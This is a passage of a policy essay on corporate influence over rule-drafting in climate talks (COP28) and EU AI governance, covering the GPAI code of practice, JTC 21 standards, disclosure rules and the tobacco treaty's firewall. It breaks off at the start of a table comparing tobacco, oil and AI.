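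CEN and CENELEC had taken unusual steps to speed up the work. In September 2025 they stopped accepting new projects that the Commission had not requested, until the requested standards had been through public enquiry (ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025)). The following month CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced two further measures:

- A small drafting group of "already-active experts" would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments", before the public enquiry.
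- If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a Formal Vote. JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version.

Several members of JTC 21 warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) also reports opposition from key people involved. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that they had consulted the Annex III organisations, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

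Comments made during the enquiry have less influence under these rules, though. Normally the drafters can revise a text between the enquiry and the Formal Vote. On the fast track, a trade union could point out a serious flaw during the enquiry, and the first edition could still be published with it. Annex III organisations also lose the chance to comment during the Formal Vote. The national bodies can still reject a draft at the enquiry, and the Commission can still refuse to publish the standard's reference.

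CEN and CENELEC did not name the drafting group's members in their announcement. Choosing people who are already active in JTC 21 makes sense when time is short, but it favours those whose employers pay them to attend, which large companies can do most easily. Civil society experts are active there too, so the group may include some.

The Commission could write its own rules, called "common specifications", if the finished standards prove inadequate. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning to do so, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime.

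## Did industry access change the texts?

Drafters rarely record why they changed a sentence, so a claim that a company changed it usually rests on indirect evidence. Four tests help to judge such a claim:

- The company stated its position before the text changed.
- The text then moved towards that position.
- No other powerful actor wanted the same change.
- The company had a channel to the people writing the text.

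A claim that passes all four tests makes a good case for influence, though not yet for capture. An outsider can often check the timing, wording and channel from documents. Ruling out other actors is much harder, and most claims fail that test. Companies look for allies, and a government with a large industry to protect may want the same change anyway. If an oil company and an oil-exporting state both oppose a sentence, and the state can block it, the sentence would probably have been removed even if the company had not attended.

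The company may still have persuaded the government years earlier, but the evidence would be in the country's capital, not in the conference records.

### The fossil-fuel wording at COP28

The hardest argument at COP28 in Dubai was over whether the final decision should call for a phase-out of fossil fuels. Early drafts included several versions of a phase-out and an option to leave the subject out. On 6 December 2023, about halfway through the conference, Haitham Al Ghais, the secretary general of the oil exporters' organisation OPEC, wrote to its members and their allies. He urged them to reject "any text or formula that targets energy", meaning fossil fuels, rather than emissions. The letter leaked, and news agencies reported it on 8 December.

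On 11 December the Emirati presidency circulated a draft that left out a phase-out and instead listed cutting the consumption and production of fossil fuels as one of several actions that countries "could" take. The EU and small island states protested, and on 13 December the Parties adopted stronger wording, which calls on them to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". The oil exporters had blocked the phase-out, but the decision still targets fossil fuels, an outcome Al Ghais had asked them to prevent.

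The letter is good evidence of what oil-exporting states wanted but poor evidence about companies, because an intergovernmental organisation sent it to governments, which could block a consensus themselves. Saudi Arabia also didn't need an oil company's delegate to persuade it, since its energy minister had said on television, before the date of the letter, that the country would not accept even a phase-down.

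For national oil companies, it is hard even to define what the company delegates added, because the state that negotiates also owns the company. The president of COP28, Sultan Al Jaber, was also chief executive of Adnoc, the Emirati state oil company, which gave Adnoc as good a channel to the drafters as any company could want. Yet he presided over the first COP decision to call for a move away from fossil fuels, and Adnoc's interests can't be separated from those of the government that had appointed him to both jobs.

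Private oil companies had long argued, like Al Ghais, that the problem is emissions, not the fuels. Their staff attended the conference, and the phase-out wording was dropped. But the United States and the EU, where most of the largest private oil companies are based, backed stronger wording than the draft of 11 December. If the companies tried to turn those governments against stronger wording in Dubai, they seem to have failed. They may have supplied arguments or wording to other delegations, but there is no public evidence of this comparable to the OPEC letter.

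Peer-reviewed research doesn't fill this gap. Xie and colleagues traced who nominated the industry's delegates to COP28 but didn't examine how those delegates affected the text. The strongest peer-reviewed evidence of industry influence on climate policy concerns a government's position. The sociologist Robert Brulle has written a history of the Global Climate Coalition, an American lobby of oil, coal, car and electricity companies that opposed binding emissions cuts in the 1990s. He concludes that it played an important part in obstructing climate action in the US and internationally.

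In talking points prepared for a 2001 meeting with the coalition, the State Department credited the group's input as part of the reason President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol. This looks like an admission of industry influence, but officials may have been flattering their visitors. Other powerful actors also wanted this outcome, including the US Senate, which had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining a treaty of that kind.

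### How discrimination left the code's mandatory list

The claim about the EU code of practice is much more specific. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required providers of the most advanced models to treat five dangers as systemic risks: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, loss of human oversight and "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Such discrimination could arise, for example, if many organisations used the same model for important automated decisions. A weaker list contained "additional risks for consideration".

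Google and Microsoft each asked, in confidential papers to the member states, for discrimination to be put on the weaker list. Corporate Europe Observatory, which saw both papers, reports that the wording of the requests was identical. The chairs made the requested change in the third draft, dated March 2025.

| Version of the code | Where discrimination appeared | What a provider had to do |
|---|---|---|
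| Second draft, December 2024 | Among five selected systemic risks | Treat it as a systemic risk |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Among "other types of risk for potential consideration" | Consider it if reasonably foreseeable; select it only if specific to the model's high-impact capabilities |
| Final text, July 2025 | Not among the four specified risks, but among examples of other risks | Draw on the examples when listing possible systemic risks |

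*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, explains that providers had to define levels for each selected risk, including a level they would not accept. Once discrimination was off the list of selected risks, providers did not have to set an unacceptable level for it. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 also objected that the companies would decide what was foreseeable.

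The change was smaller than critics sometimes say. The second draft had already put child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent on the weaker list. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter to Commissioner Virkkunen, nevertheless includes both among the risks to fundamental rights that it says the third draft downgraded. Discrimination was the only one of the five selected risks that the companies reportedly asked the drafters to demote.

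The final text partly reversed the change, but Google and Microsoft still got the main thing they had asked for. The copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* doesn't include discrimination among its four specified risks. An appendix does list non-discrimination among the examples that signatories "will draw upon" when compiling their list of possible risks, which is firmer than "potential consideration". The appendices also mention discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk. A provider therefore has to consider discrimination, but it can still conclude that the risk isn't systemic, because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

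The identical wording is evidence of how the two companies prepared their request, but not of why the chairs made the change. The companies may have coordinated, as Corporate Europe Observatory concludes, or both may have copied a text from a trade association or law firm.

### Who else wanted the change?

The American government wanted a lighter code. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned at the Paris summit that EU regulation could "kill" AI, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs in response to fines or taxes on American technology companies. The US Mission's letter against the code is a weaker explanation for the third draft, since the press reported it only in late April, more than a month after that draft appeared, though the letter could have affected the final text. American officials did not mention discrimination in any of the reported complaints, so the complaints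 may explain why the drafters felt pressure to cut something, but not why they chose discrimination.

The Commission had its own reasons for wanting lighter rules. It had promised to cut regulation to make Europe more competitive, and had dropped a proposed law that would have let consumers claim compensation for harm caused by AI. The independent chairs wrote the code, but the AI Office gave them legal advice, so the Commission had a channel to the drafters as well. This political shift may partly have been a response to lobbying. Virkkunen's promise of no extra burden came a week after Meta and Google criticised the code.

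The best rival explanation is legal. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A simple program for sorting job applications can also discriminate, so discrimination is arguably not specific to advanced models. In the third draft, the chairs added that other laws, including the EU's data protection law and its rules for online platforms, dealt better with the risks they had moved.

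CDT disputes both points. The same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, and the Act's preamble gives discrimination as an example of the risks at stake. CDT also cites research in which larger language models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers, which suggests that greater capability can make the problem worse. As for the other laws, the EU's risk assessments for online platforms apply only to services with at least 45 million users in the EU, and most of the AI Act's protections cover finished systems, not the models inside them. The chairs had the stronger argument on the definition, because the articles of an EU law are binding and its preamble only helps interpret them. CDT's argument that the other laws leave gaps is stronger.

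The legal doubt also seems to be older than the companies' papers. In a note printed in the second draft, the AI Office wrote that everyone must interpret the concept of systemic risk the same way, and that the lists of risks might belong in its own guidelines instead. The two companies' papers were comments on that draft, so they could hardly have prompted the note. After finishing the code, the chairs responsible for the safety chapter publicly urged the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and they seem to have held this view sincerely.

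Still, the definition was the same in December 2024, when the chairs put discrimination on the mandatory list, so the definition alone can't explain why they had moved discrimination off that list by March. Someone may have persuaded them in between. Google and Microsoft had argued in their papers that parts of the code went "beyond the scope of the AI Act", and could discuss the text with the chairs in the provider workshops. Corporate lobbying and a sincere change of legal opinion are therefore compatible explanations. The European Commission attributed the third draft's improvements to feedback on the second, but did not say whose feedback had led to which change.

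Companies did not all want the same text. In its *EU AI Act* comments on the third draft of the code, Hugging Face objected to the selected risks still listed, as it had since the first draft. It wanted the code to let companies concentrate on more immediate concerns, but the chairs kept the list.

### Copyright, and what the companies lost

An insider at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry fought the copyright measures harder than anything else in the code. Google and Microsoft complained in their papers that the measures would reverse the burden of proof by making them show that they had complied. Providers had been expected to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they got from others, but the third draft relaxed this, requiring only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

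Another of the Observatory's examples is less convincing. It writes that a ban on "copyright infringing uses of the model" became a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. In the second draft, however, providers had to put that ban in their terms of use for customers. A separate measure covered the model's own output, and it already required only "best efforts" to keep a model from reproducing works it had trained on. It is fairer to compare best efforts with reasonable efforts, a change that weakened the duty but did not remove a prohibition.

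Other changes suited companies, but no company is reported to have asked for them. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the performance indicators that the earlier draft would have used to track compliance, and sharpened the reporting duties instead. The chairs described their work on the third draft as streamlining and simplifying. CDT also found that the third draft made publication of companies' safety documents the exception, whereas the second draft had encouraged it. Companies may well have lobbied for both changes, but without a documented request neither passes even the first test.

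The companies did not get everything they wanted. The same insider reported that industry resisted external evaluation, in which outside experts check a model for systemic risks. CDT acknowledged that the chairs nevertheless strengthened this requirement in the third draft, with a first assessment due before a model goes on the market. The final code published by the European Commission kept the requirement but added two exemptions. A provider can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one that has already complied with the code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The code also strictly defines an independent evaluator as someone with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company.

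Companies with access did not always get the text they wanted. Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and still refused to sign the final version, so the concessions evidently did not satisfy every company. The companies that wanted ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard for quality management under the AI Act lost that dispute.

### What experts say about the channels

Cases like these come to light because somebody leaks a document, so they may not be typical. Interviews offer a broader view but rely on people's impressions. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the lead researcher held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. Most worked in the United States. He asked what goals AI regulation should have, showed the experts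 a table of ways companies can influence policy, and asked which mattered most. Two other researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture, for example through research funding | 10 |
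| Information management: withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about corporate influence. Their main fear was weak regulation or none, rather than the older worry that large firms would use strict rules to keep out competitors. They also named 14 different goals for regulation, so they may not have agreed on what a captured policy looks like.

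Fifteen of the 17 experts considered agenda-setting important, but the interviews can't show that this or any other channel changed policy. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random or interview anyone then employed by a company developing general-purpose models. They also showed everyone the list of channels, which may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews took place before drafting of the EU code began.

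Even so, they expose a weakness in the four tests. If companies exert influence mostly by setting the agenda, comparing successive drafts will miss much of that influence, because it will already be in the first one. Wei and colleagues give the example of companies publishing their own safety policies, which then become the starting point for regulation. The EU code's safety chapter is built around a "Safety and Security Framework" for each provider, much like the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul, and the chairs listed "industry best practice" among their sources. The similarity may reflect good sense, since Wei and colleagues stress that self-regulation can be useful, and drafters would have had little reason to ignore an existing method.

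In a newer study, researchers at four universities analysed news articles published around large AI events and found 27 known patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The study shows which tactics journalists have reported, but it doesn't measure how often those tactics succeed.

### What the public comments can show

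Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. They started with 13,698 comments and removed short ones, supplementary files and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 to analyse. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. On comments the researchers had labelled by hand, the model scored between 0.81 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no missed and no false citations. The researchers then compared types of commenter statistically, controlling for the comment's length, the organisation behind it and the consultation it answered.

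For comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

Trade associations complicate that result, because they cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses. Companies may leave detailed legal argument to their associations and, if so, counting the two separately understates what industry supplies. Self-citation was also very uneven, with 38 organisations of various kinds accounting for 55% of all cases.

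The study did not measure whether any comment changed a rule. Many of the 40 consultations had not led to regulation, so there was often no final text to compare. The study also covers only public comments, whereas Google and Microsoft made their request about discrimination in private. In earlier research on other US rules, some studies found that businesses had a disproportionate effect, while recent ones that used computers to analyze large numbers of comments found at best weak links between what commenters asked for and what the final rules contained.

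### How strong is the case?

| Test | Phase-out wording at COP28 | Discrimination in the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Position stated beforehand | Yes, but in general terms | Yes, as a specific request |
| Text moved towards it | Partly | Yes, with a small step back in the final version |
| No other powerful actor wanted it | No: oil-exporting states did | Doubtful: the US and the Commission wanted lighter rules, and the chairs had legal grounds |
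| Channel to the drafters | Clear for Adnoc, mostly unknown for private companies | Yes: provider workshops and member states |

Oil interests almost certainly weakened the COP28 decision, but the evidence points to governments, and the case that company delegates made a separate difference is weak. Strengthening that case would take a document showing that a government changed its position in Dubai at a company's request.

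The case that industry access changed the EU code is moderately strong. Google and Microsoft had access to the drafters, asked for one precise change, and got it. Other powerful actors wanted a lighter code in general, but none is on record as asking for this change. The companies' lobbying plausibly helped settle a legal question that was already open, which would count as influence. Whether it was also capture depends on whether the law required the chairs to read "systemic risk" so narrowly, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about that.

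## Would disclosure rules limit capture in AI governance?

The public knows what Google and Microsoft asked for on discrimination only because Corporate Europe Observatory saw two confidential papers. A good disclosure rule would make people less dependent on such luck. The climate conferences have had a disclosure rule since 2023, but it covers who the participants are and who pays for them, not what they ask for.

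### What the secretariat asks of COP participants

The UNFCCC secretariat announced its first disclosure rule as registration for COP28 opened. *UN vows more 'transparency' of climate talks attendance* (Mivielle, 2023) reported the secretariat's admission that there had "not been full transparency" about who took part. In its manual for governments, the secretariat only "encourages" people to disclose their affiliation, and publishes the fact that they declined if they do not. In Inside Climate News' *UN Adds New Disclosure Requirements For Upcoming COP28*, however, a campaigner from Corporate Accountability described this disclosure as mandatory.

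The secretariat added three items for COP30, which it explains in UNFCCC's *Changes to the registration system and process*.

| What the secretariat asks for | Since | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Home organisation, department, job title and relationship to the nominator | COP28 | All participants |
| Type of home organisation, chosen from a menu | COP30 | Observers and holders of "global climate action" badges |
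| Who funded the person's participation, and what type of body the funder is | COP30 | The same two groups |
| A declaration that the person's participation is in line with the aims of the climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement | COP30 | The same two groups |

Participants can decline to answer any of these questions, and the published list will show that they did. UNFCCC's *Admitted Observer Organizations (IGOs & NGOs) User Manual* (2025) calls the fields on employer and funding "mandatory", but this seems to mean only that a nominator has to enter something, even a refusal. The Independent's *Cop30 climate talks in Brazil see record presence of fossil fuel lobbyists* overstates the new rules when it reports that they compel observers to state their funding.

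The funding question is also narrow. According to the UNFCCC manual, it concerns the organisation that directly paid for travel or participation, so nobody has to trace the original donor. If an oil company gives money to a trade association that then buys the plane ticket, the correct answer is the association. The declaration of alignment is a statement of opinion, which an oil company can make as easily as a campaign group.

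Nobody appears to check the answers on the registration form. Participants have no access to the registration system, so the organisation or government that nominates them fills in the form. The UNFCCC secretariat notes that it generates the participant list from those entries. The manuals set out deadlines and quotas but no procedure for verifying the answers.

### The gap for government badges

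The questions added for COP30 do not apply to people on government badges, whether in the official delegation or on Party overflow badges. The UNFCCC secretariat's provisional list for COP30 has 23,509 people on government badges and 13,402 in the groups that the questions cover. Those groups made up slightly under a third of everyone registered, excluding support staff. Nearly half of the people whom Kick Big Polluters Out classed as fossil-fuel lobbyists at the conference had government badges. The questions also did not apply to the host country's 1,077 guests.

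A UNFCCC spokesperson told The Independent that "national governments have sole authority to decide who is in their delegations". The secretariat therefore can't turn a delegate away, but that is no reason for it not to ask who paid for the delegate's flight, since it already asks government delegates who employs them.

Governments could close the gap themselves. Before COP30, the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International asked national delegations to sign an integrity pledge with eight commitments (Transparency International's *COP30 talks at risk*). Brazil, the host, had invited the public to apply for places in its delegation. Transparency International complained that Brazil had no mechanism for managing or disclosing applicants' conflicts of interest.

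### How many people decline to answer

At COP31, 19% of the people on national delegations had not disclosed their relationship to the delegation, according to a Transparency International analysis reported by Down To Earth. Brice Böhmer, the organisation's climate governance expert, said that the public "should be able to see who is behind each badge".

The 19% is reported only as people who disclosed nothing. Transparency International's *Transparency concerns at COP30* put the share at 54% the year before, but that figure also includes people who gave a vague answer such as "Guest" or "Other". Transparency International saw little improvement between the two conferences, so its COP30 figure on the narrower measure was presumably close to 19%. Its figures for COP29 cover all participants, not only national delegations. Its *International Anti-Corruption Day 2024* (2024) reports that about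 half gave no answer or a vague one, and that nearly one in six failed to give details of their affiliation.

A missing affiliation is weak evidence that a delegate is a hidden lobbyist. At COP30, Russia, Tanzania, South Africa and Mexico gave no affiliation for anyone on a Party badge. Most of those people were probably civil servants whose governments had skipped the question, but the missing information makes it harder to find the few who were not.

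A full answer can also mislead a reader who looks only at the nominator. Head Topics reports that at COP31, BlackRock, the American investment company, appeared in France's delegation, and ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, appeared under the US Chamber of Commerce. Critics of the industry also attend under other organisations' names. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic US senator who campaigns on climate policy, went to COP30 with a badge in the name of GLOBE, an international group of legislators, because the State Department would not support his trip (Fox News' *White House dubs Dem a scam victim*).

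At COP31, Whitehouse proposed a tougher rule, under which nobody would get in without filling in a form about money in the climate field, with names, amounts and dates. Head Topics describes it as a question about who funded the attendees. ExxonMobil could easily answer that question, because it pays for its own staff. Whitehouse was targeting companies that pose as responsible while hiding their support for fossil fuels, and asking whom they have funded would reveal more. The answer could link a company to a think tank or association that argues its case under another name.

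### What disclosure has achieved so far

Disclosure has made industry delegates easier to count, as the jump in Kick Big Polluters Out's figures for COP28 suggests, but there is no good evidence that it has kept any of them away. The coalition's count fell over the next two conferences, but total registration fell faster, and the counts from before COP28 can't serve as a baseline. Nor has anyone shown that disclosure made the industry less influential. In 2023, Alice Harrison of Global Witness welcomed the rule but told Mivielle that it would not stop delegates with fossil-fuel links from attending. Global Witness' *COP Lobbyists Disclosure Requirements a Huge Win for People Over Polluters* (2025) called the COP30 additions a "big win" but noted that they left out national delegations.

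### Why disclosing a conflict can backfire

Experiments suggest that disclosure can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar they saw briefly and from a distance. Each guesser received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate and others if it was high. Some guessers whose advisers benefited from a high guess knew about this incentive.

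In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers gave more inflated advice when their conflict of interest was disclosed than when it was hidden. People who knew about the conflict when they used the advice to make a guess discounted it too little, so they did worse than those who didn't know. The researchers suggested that the advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected their advice to be discounted, or because they felt less obliged to be honest with someone who had been warned.

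Later experiments make the picture less gloomy:

- In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers found that people discounted biased advice better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice.
- Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people can feel pressure to follow an adviser who has just admitted a conflict, since refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker if somebody else disclosed the conflict or if people could decide in private.
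- In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict at all. Knowing that they would have to disclose it led more of them to avoid it.

The people in these experiments were mostly strangers dealing with each other once, while drafters of AI rules are specialists who hear from the same companies for months and can ask others whether a claim is true. Still, the drafters depend on companies for facts they can't check themselves, much like the guessers with the jar. The results also suggest that an organiser should collect disclosures and pass them on, rather than have participants announce their own conflicts in the meeting. And disclosure should have more effect on people who can avoid a conflict. A consultant can turn down a client, but an engineer at Google would have to change jobs to stop having an interest in Google's success.

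### What the AI forums disclose now

The European Union has the most developed disclosure system of any body involved in these forums, although it did not design the system for them. Its Transparency Register is a public database of organisations that lobby the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, which run it jointly. Companies estimate what they spend on lobbying EU institutions, consultancies name the clients for whom they lobby, and non-commercial organisations name any donor that gives more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of their budget.

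Registration is formally voluntary, but commissioners and senior officials generally meet only registered lobbyists, and they must publish details of those meetings. Since January 2025, this duty has applied to all Commission managers and has included publishing minutes.

These rules cover only part of industry's involvement in the code of practice and the standards. The chairs who wrote the code were outside experts, not Commission managers, so the duty to publish meetings probably did not apply to the provider workshops. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so a consultant who speaks in their joint committee, JTC 21, is not meeting an official. An EU register also does not cover a summit hosted by India or Switzerland.

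The forums' own participant lists add little information. The lists for Bletchley and Seoul name only organisations. A participant in the drafting of the code asked for a list of individuals but did not get one. JTC 21 has no public list of participants and no record of its experts' employers.

### One form, three people

Suppose that every AI forum adopted the COP form and added the question about whom the participant's organisation has funded. Three hypothetical participants, all connected to the same AI company, fill it in truthfully. The first is a consultant who advises the company and sits on a national standards committee. The second works for the company and was invited to a summit by the host government. The third is a researcher who comments on the code of practice on behalf of a think tank that has twenty corporate members, including the company.

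| Question on the form | Consultant | Company employee | Think-tank researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominated you? | National standards body | Host government | The think tank |
| Who employs you, and what type of organisation is it? | A consultancy (business) | The AI company (business) | The think tank (research) |
| Who directly paid for you to take part? | The consultancy | The AI company | The think tank |
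| Whom has your organisation funded in this field? | Nobody | The think tank, among others | Nobody |

The second answer clearly shows the employee's interest. If the host's list named only the nominator, as a COP badge does, the employee would look like a guest of the government.

The consultant has answered honestly, but her interest doesn't appear anywhere in her disclosure. The funding question even works in her favour, because her firm did pay for her time, and her client paid the firm for other work. COP-style disclosure therefore fails for the kind of participant that people in JTC 21 complain about most.

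The researcher's form doesn't show the company's payment to the think tank, but the company employee's form does. Somebody would have to notice the payment and connect the two forms, even though the employee went to a summit and the researcher helped draft a code. This is the best argument for asking companies whom they fund. Asking helps only if the company itself attends one of the forums and the forums publish the answers so that people can search them across events.

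Participants would disclose both missing connections if forums also asked, "Which of your organisation's clients, members or donors would this text affect?" Consultancies and non-profits already give similar information in the EU register, but the think tank's members could fall below its threshold of 10% of the budget. If the twenty corporate members funded the whole budget in equal shares, each would contribute only 5%. A rule for AI forums would need a lower threshold, or a total for each industry. It should apply equally to non-profits whose donors hold shares in AI companies.

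Even the improved form shows only that a person has an interest. The researcher may disagree with the company, and the consultant may have given the committee sound advice. Treating every connection as proof of bias would make the forums worse, because nearly everyone with relevant experience has some connection to declare.

### Privacy and open discussion

People and companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some of this information private. An employee's name on a public list can attract abuse. A campaigner from an authoritarian country may be in danger if the list shows that a foreign foundation paid for the ticket, which is a good reason to let participants decline to disclose. A company that pays a consultant may not want its competitors to know which standards it is preparing for.

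The EU's highest court has ruled both for and against making EU bodies disclose who took part in their work. In *Bavarian Lager* (2010), it allowed the Commission to withhold the names of some people who had attended a meeting with the brewing industry, because the company requesting the names had not shown why it needed them. In 2015, the environmental law group ClientEarth and the Pesticide Action Network challenged the European Food Safety Authority's refusal to reveal which outside expert had made which comments on draft guidance about pesticides. The court ruled that this information was necessary to check whether each expert was impartial, partly because there was specific evidence of links between several of them and industry.

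These rulings don't bind JTC 21, which is not an EU institution. But they suggest that privacy is a weak reason for concealing who employs the people who write texts with legal effects. Privacy is a better reason for withholding home addresses, junior employees' names or the funders of someone at risk.

The second objection is that disclosure could make discussions less candid. An engineer may be more willing to admit that a safety test works badly if the remark won't appear in a newspaper next to the employer's name, and drafters need to hear such things. That supports the Chatham House rule, but it doesn't require a secret guest list. A committee can publish the names of its members and their employers without revealing who said what.

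### Where a rule would help most

JTC 21 has the most to gain from disclosure rules. Each expert could tell the national standards body who employs them and which of their clients have a stake in the work. CEN and CENELEC could then give the other experts the full list and publish at least the number of experts from each employer. The chair of a meeting would then know whether seven raised hands represented seven organisations or one. Some consultants might leave rather than name their clients, and the committee is already short of technical experts. If a contract forbids naming the client, the consultant could at least state the client's industry.

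A form of this kind would add less for the code of practice. Google and Microsoft took part under their own names, and everyone knew they had a commercial interest. The form could reveal funding links among the hundreds of other organisations, but the important missing information was what the companies had asked for. In *Why COP31 must break free from fossil fuel influence*, Suba (2026) sets out Transparency International's demand that the COP31 presidency publish summaries of its meetings with outside groups, along with its funding and partnerships. A similar duty on the chairs and the AI Office would have come closer to providing the missing information, by showing which subjects the providers raised with them.

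It would still have missed the two papers on discrimination, because Google and Microsoft sent those to the member states. Those papers would have become public only if national governments had been required to publish what companies sent them about the code. The climate rule has a similar gap, since it requires the least from people who enter through a government.

At the AI summits, most company representatives also attend openly, so asking who employs them would tell the public little new. A list of who attended each session would be more useful, because outsiders could use it to test the complaint that the closed meetings admit companies and leave out civil society. Organisers already need such a list for security, so producing it would take little extra work. For the Geneva summit, the Swiss government could publish these lists along with each sponsor's name and the amount it gave.

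## Should AI companies be kept out of the rooms where rules are drafted?

Disclosure shows who is taking part but doesn't exclude anyone. A firewall keeps out people with a conflict of interest, and many climate campaigners want one at the COPs. Corporate Accountability argues in *It’s past time the UN kicked Big Polluters out* (2025) that there should be no fossil-fuel lobbyists at treaty talks. The campaigners' model is the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty.

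### What the tobacco treaty requires

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control came into force in 2005. Its Article 5.3 obliges the Parties to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law. The article doesn't explain how, so in 2008 the Parties adopted guidelines. These start from the principle that the industry's interests conflict fundamentally and irreconcilably with public health, and recommend that governments:

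- meet tobacco companies only when they strictly need to in order to regulate them, and in public where possible
- reject partnerships with the industry, and voluntary codes that it offers in place of enforceable law
- refuse draft laws that the industry wrote or helped to write
- keep the industry's employees off bodies that set tobacco policy and out of delegations to the treaty's conferences
- treat state-owned tobacco companies like any others

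A government may therefore still ask a tobacco company for sales figures or invite it to a public hearing, but it shouldn't let the company write the rules or sit on the committee that writes them. The article binds the Parties, while the guidelines are only recommendations.

At conferences of the tobacco control treaty, an NGO can become an observer only if its aims fit those of the treaty, which shuts out tobacco trade associations. The climate convention has no such test. Under its Article 7, an organisation "qualified in matters covered by the Convention" may attend unless a third of the Parties present object, and an association of oil producers can easily claim to be qualified.

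Governments choose their own delegates to the tobacco conferences, as they do at a COP, and the guidelines only advise against picking people from the industry. In Moscow in 2014, the Parties also closed their meetings to the public because they were concerned that industry staff were attending as ordinary visitors. This made the talks harder for everyone else to follow, and it did not keep the companies away from the delegates. Reuters reported in 2017, from internal documents, that Philip Morris International had run an operation from a Delhi hotel during the 2016 conference and met delegates away from the venue. The company replied that talking to governments was an everyday part of business in a regulated industry.

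Governments also follow the guidelines unevenly at home. In 2017, Gary Fooks and colleagues compared governments' rules and reports with the guidelines and found that implementation was low overall. The 2023 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, compiled by civil society groups, covered 90 countries, and more scores had worsened than improved since the previous edition. The index relies on public evidence, so a country whose officials meet companies in secret may score too well.

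The European Commission may be an example. The Examination's *Top EU watchdog to investigate tobacco industry’s undisclosed meetings with EU staff* (2026) describes at least six undisclosed meetings between Commission staff and Philip Morris International from September 2022 through 2024. According to documents that a French anti-tobacco group obtained, the company sought help against tobacco policies or taxes in ten countries. Commission staff raised the company's complaints with Turkish officials, and the Commission listed Mexico's ban on heated tobacco as a trade barrier. The documents were heavily redacted and, for most of the ten countries, don't show whether anyone followed up on the requests.

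The Commission told The Examination that it "strictly follows" the treaty and avoids such meetings unless strictly necessary. The European Ombudsman had already faulted the Commission in December 2023 for failing to disclose meetings with the industry. In August 2026 the Ombudsman opened a new inquiry and asked for a full list of meetings and calls since 2023.

### Why the climate talks have no firewall

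The dispute over a similar rule for the climate talks dates from May 2016, when developing countries at a negotiating session in Bonn, with Ecuador and Venezuela among the most vocal, asked the UNFCCC to address conflicts of interest. The United States, the EU and Australia resisted. Opponents argued that "conflict of interest" had no agreed meaning in the talks, which they said should stay open to the companies that would have to invest in cleaner energy. A 2017 workshop discussed conflicts of interest as part of a wider debate about observers, but the Parties did not agree on a policy. The closest they have come since is the disclosure rule for participants, which excludes nobody.

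The objection about definitions had some merit, as Kick Big Polluters Out's difficulties with wind-energy associations and energy ministries show. It also suited governments that bring oil executives to the talks. Ecuador and Venezuela, on the other side of the debate, both have state oil companies. A rule aimed only at private multinationals would have affected them little, but one modelled on the tobacco guidelines would have covered those companies too.

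Corporate Accountability wants the UN Secretary-General to act. He can press for a firewall, but he can't impose one on the Parties, who decide by consensus. Any state that owns an oil company could therefore hold up a rule against oil companies.

The group's own figures support both sides of the argument. It says that 90 oil and gas companies that sent people to the COPs between 2021 and 2024 produced nearly 60% of the world's oil and gas in 2024. Campaigners can cite this as evidence of the scale of the conflict of interest, while a government that wants to negotiate production cuts or methane controls can cite it as a reason to have the companies nearby.

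### The argument for a firewall around AI

The case for excluding AI companies altogether rests on four premises, and each fares differently for tobacco, oil and AI.

| Premise | Tobacco | Oil | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
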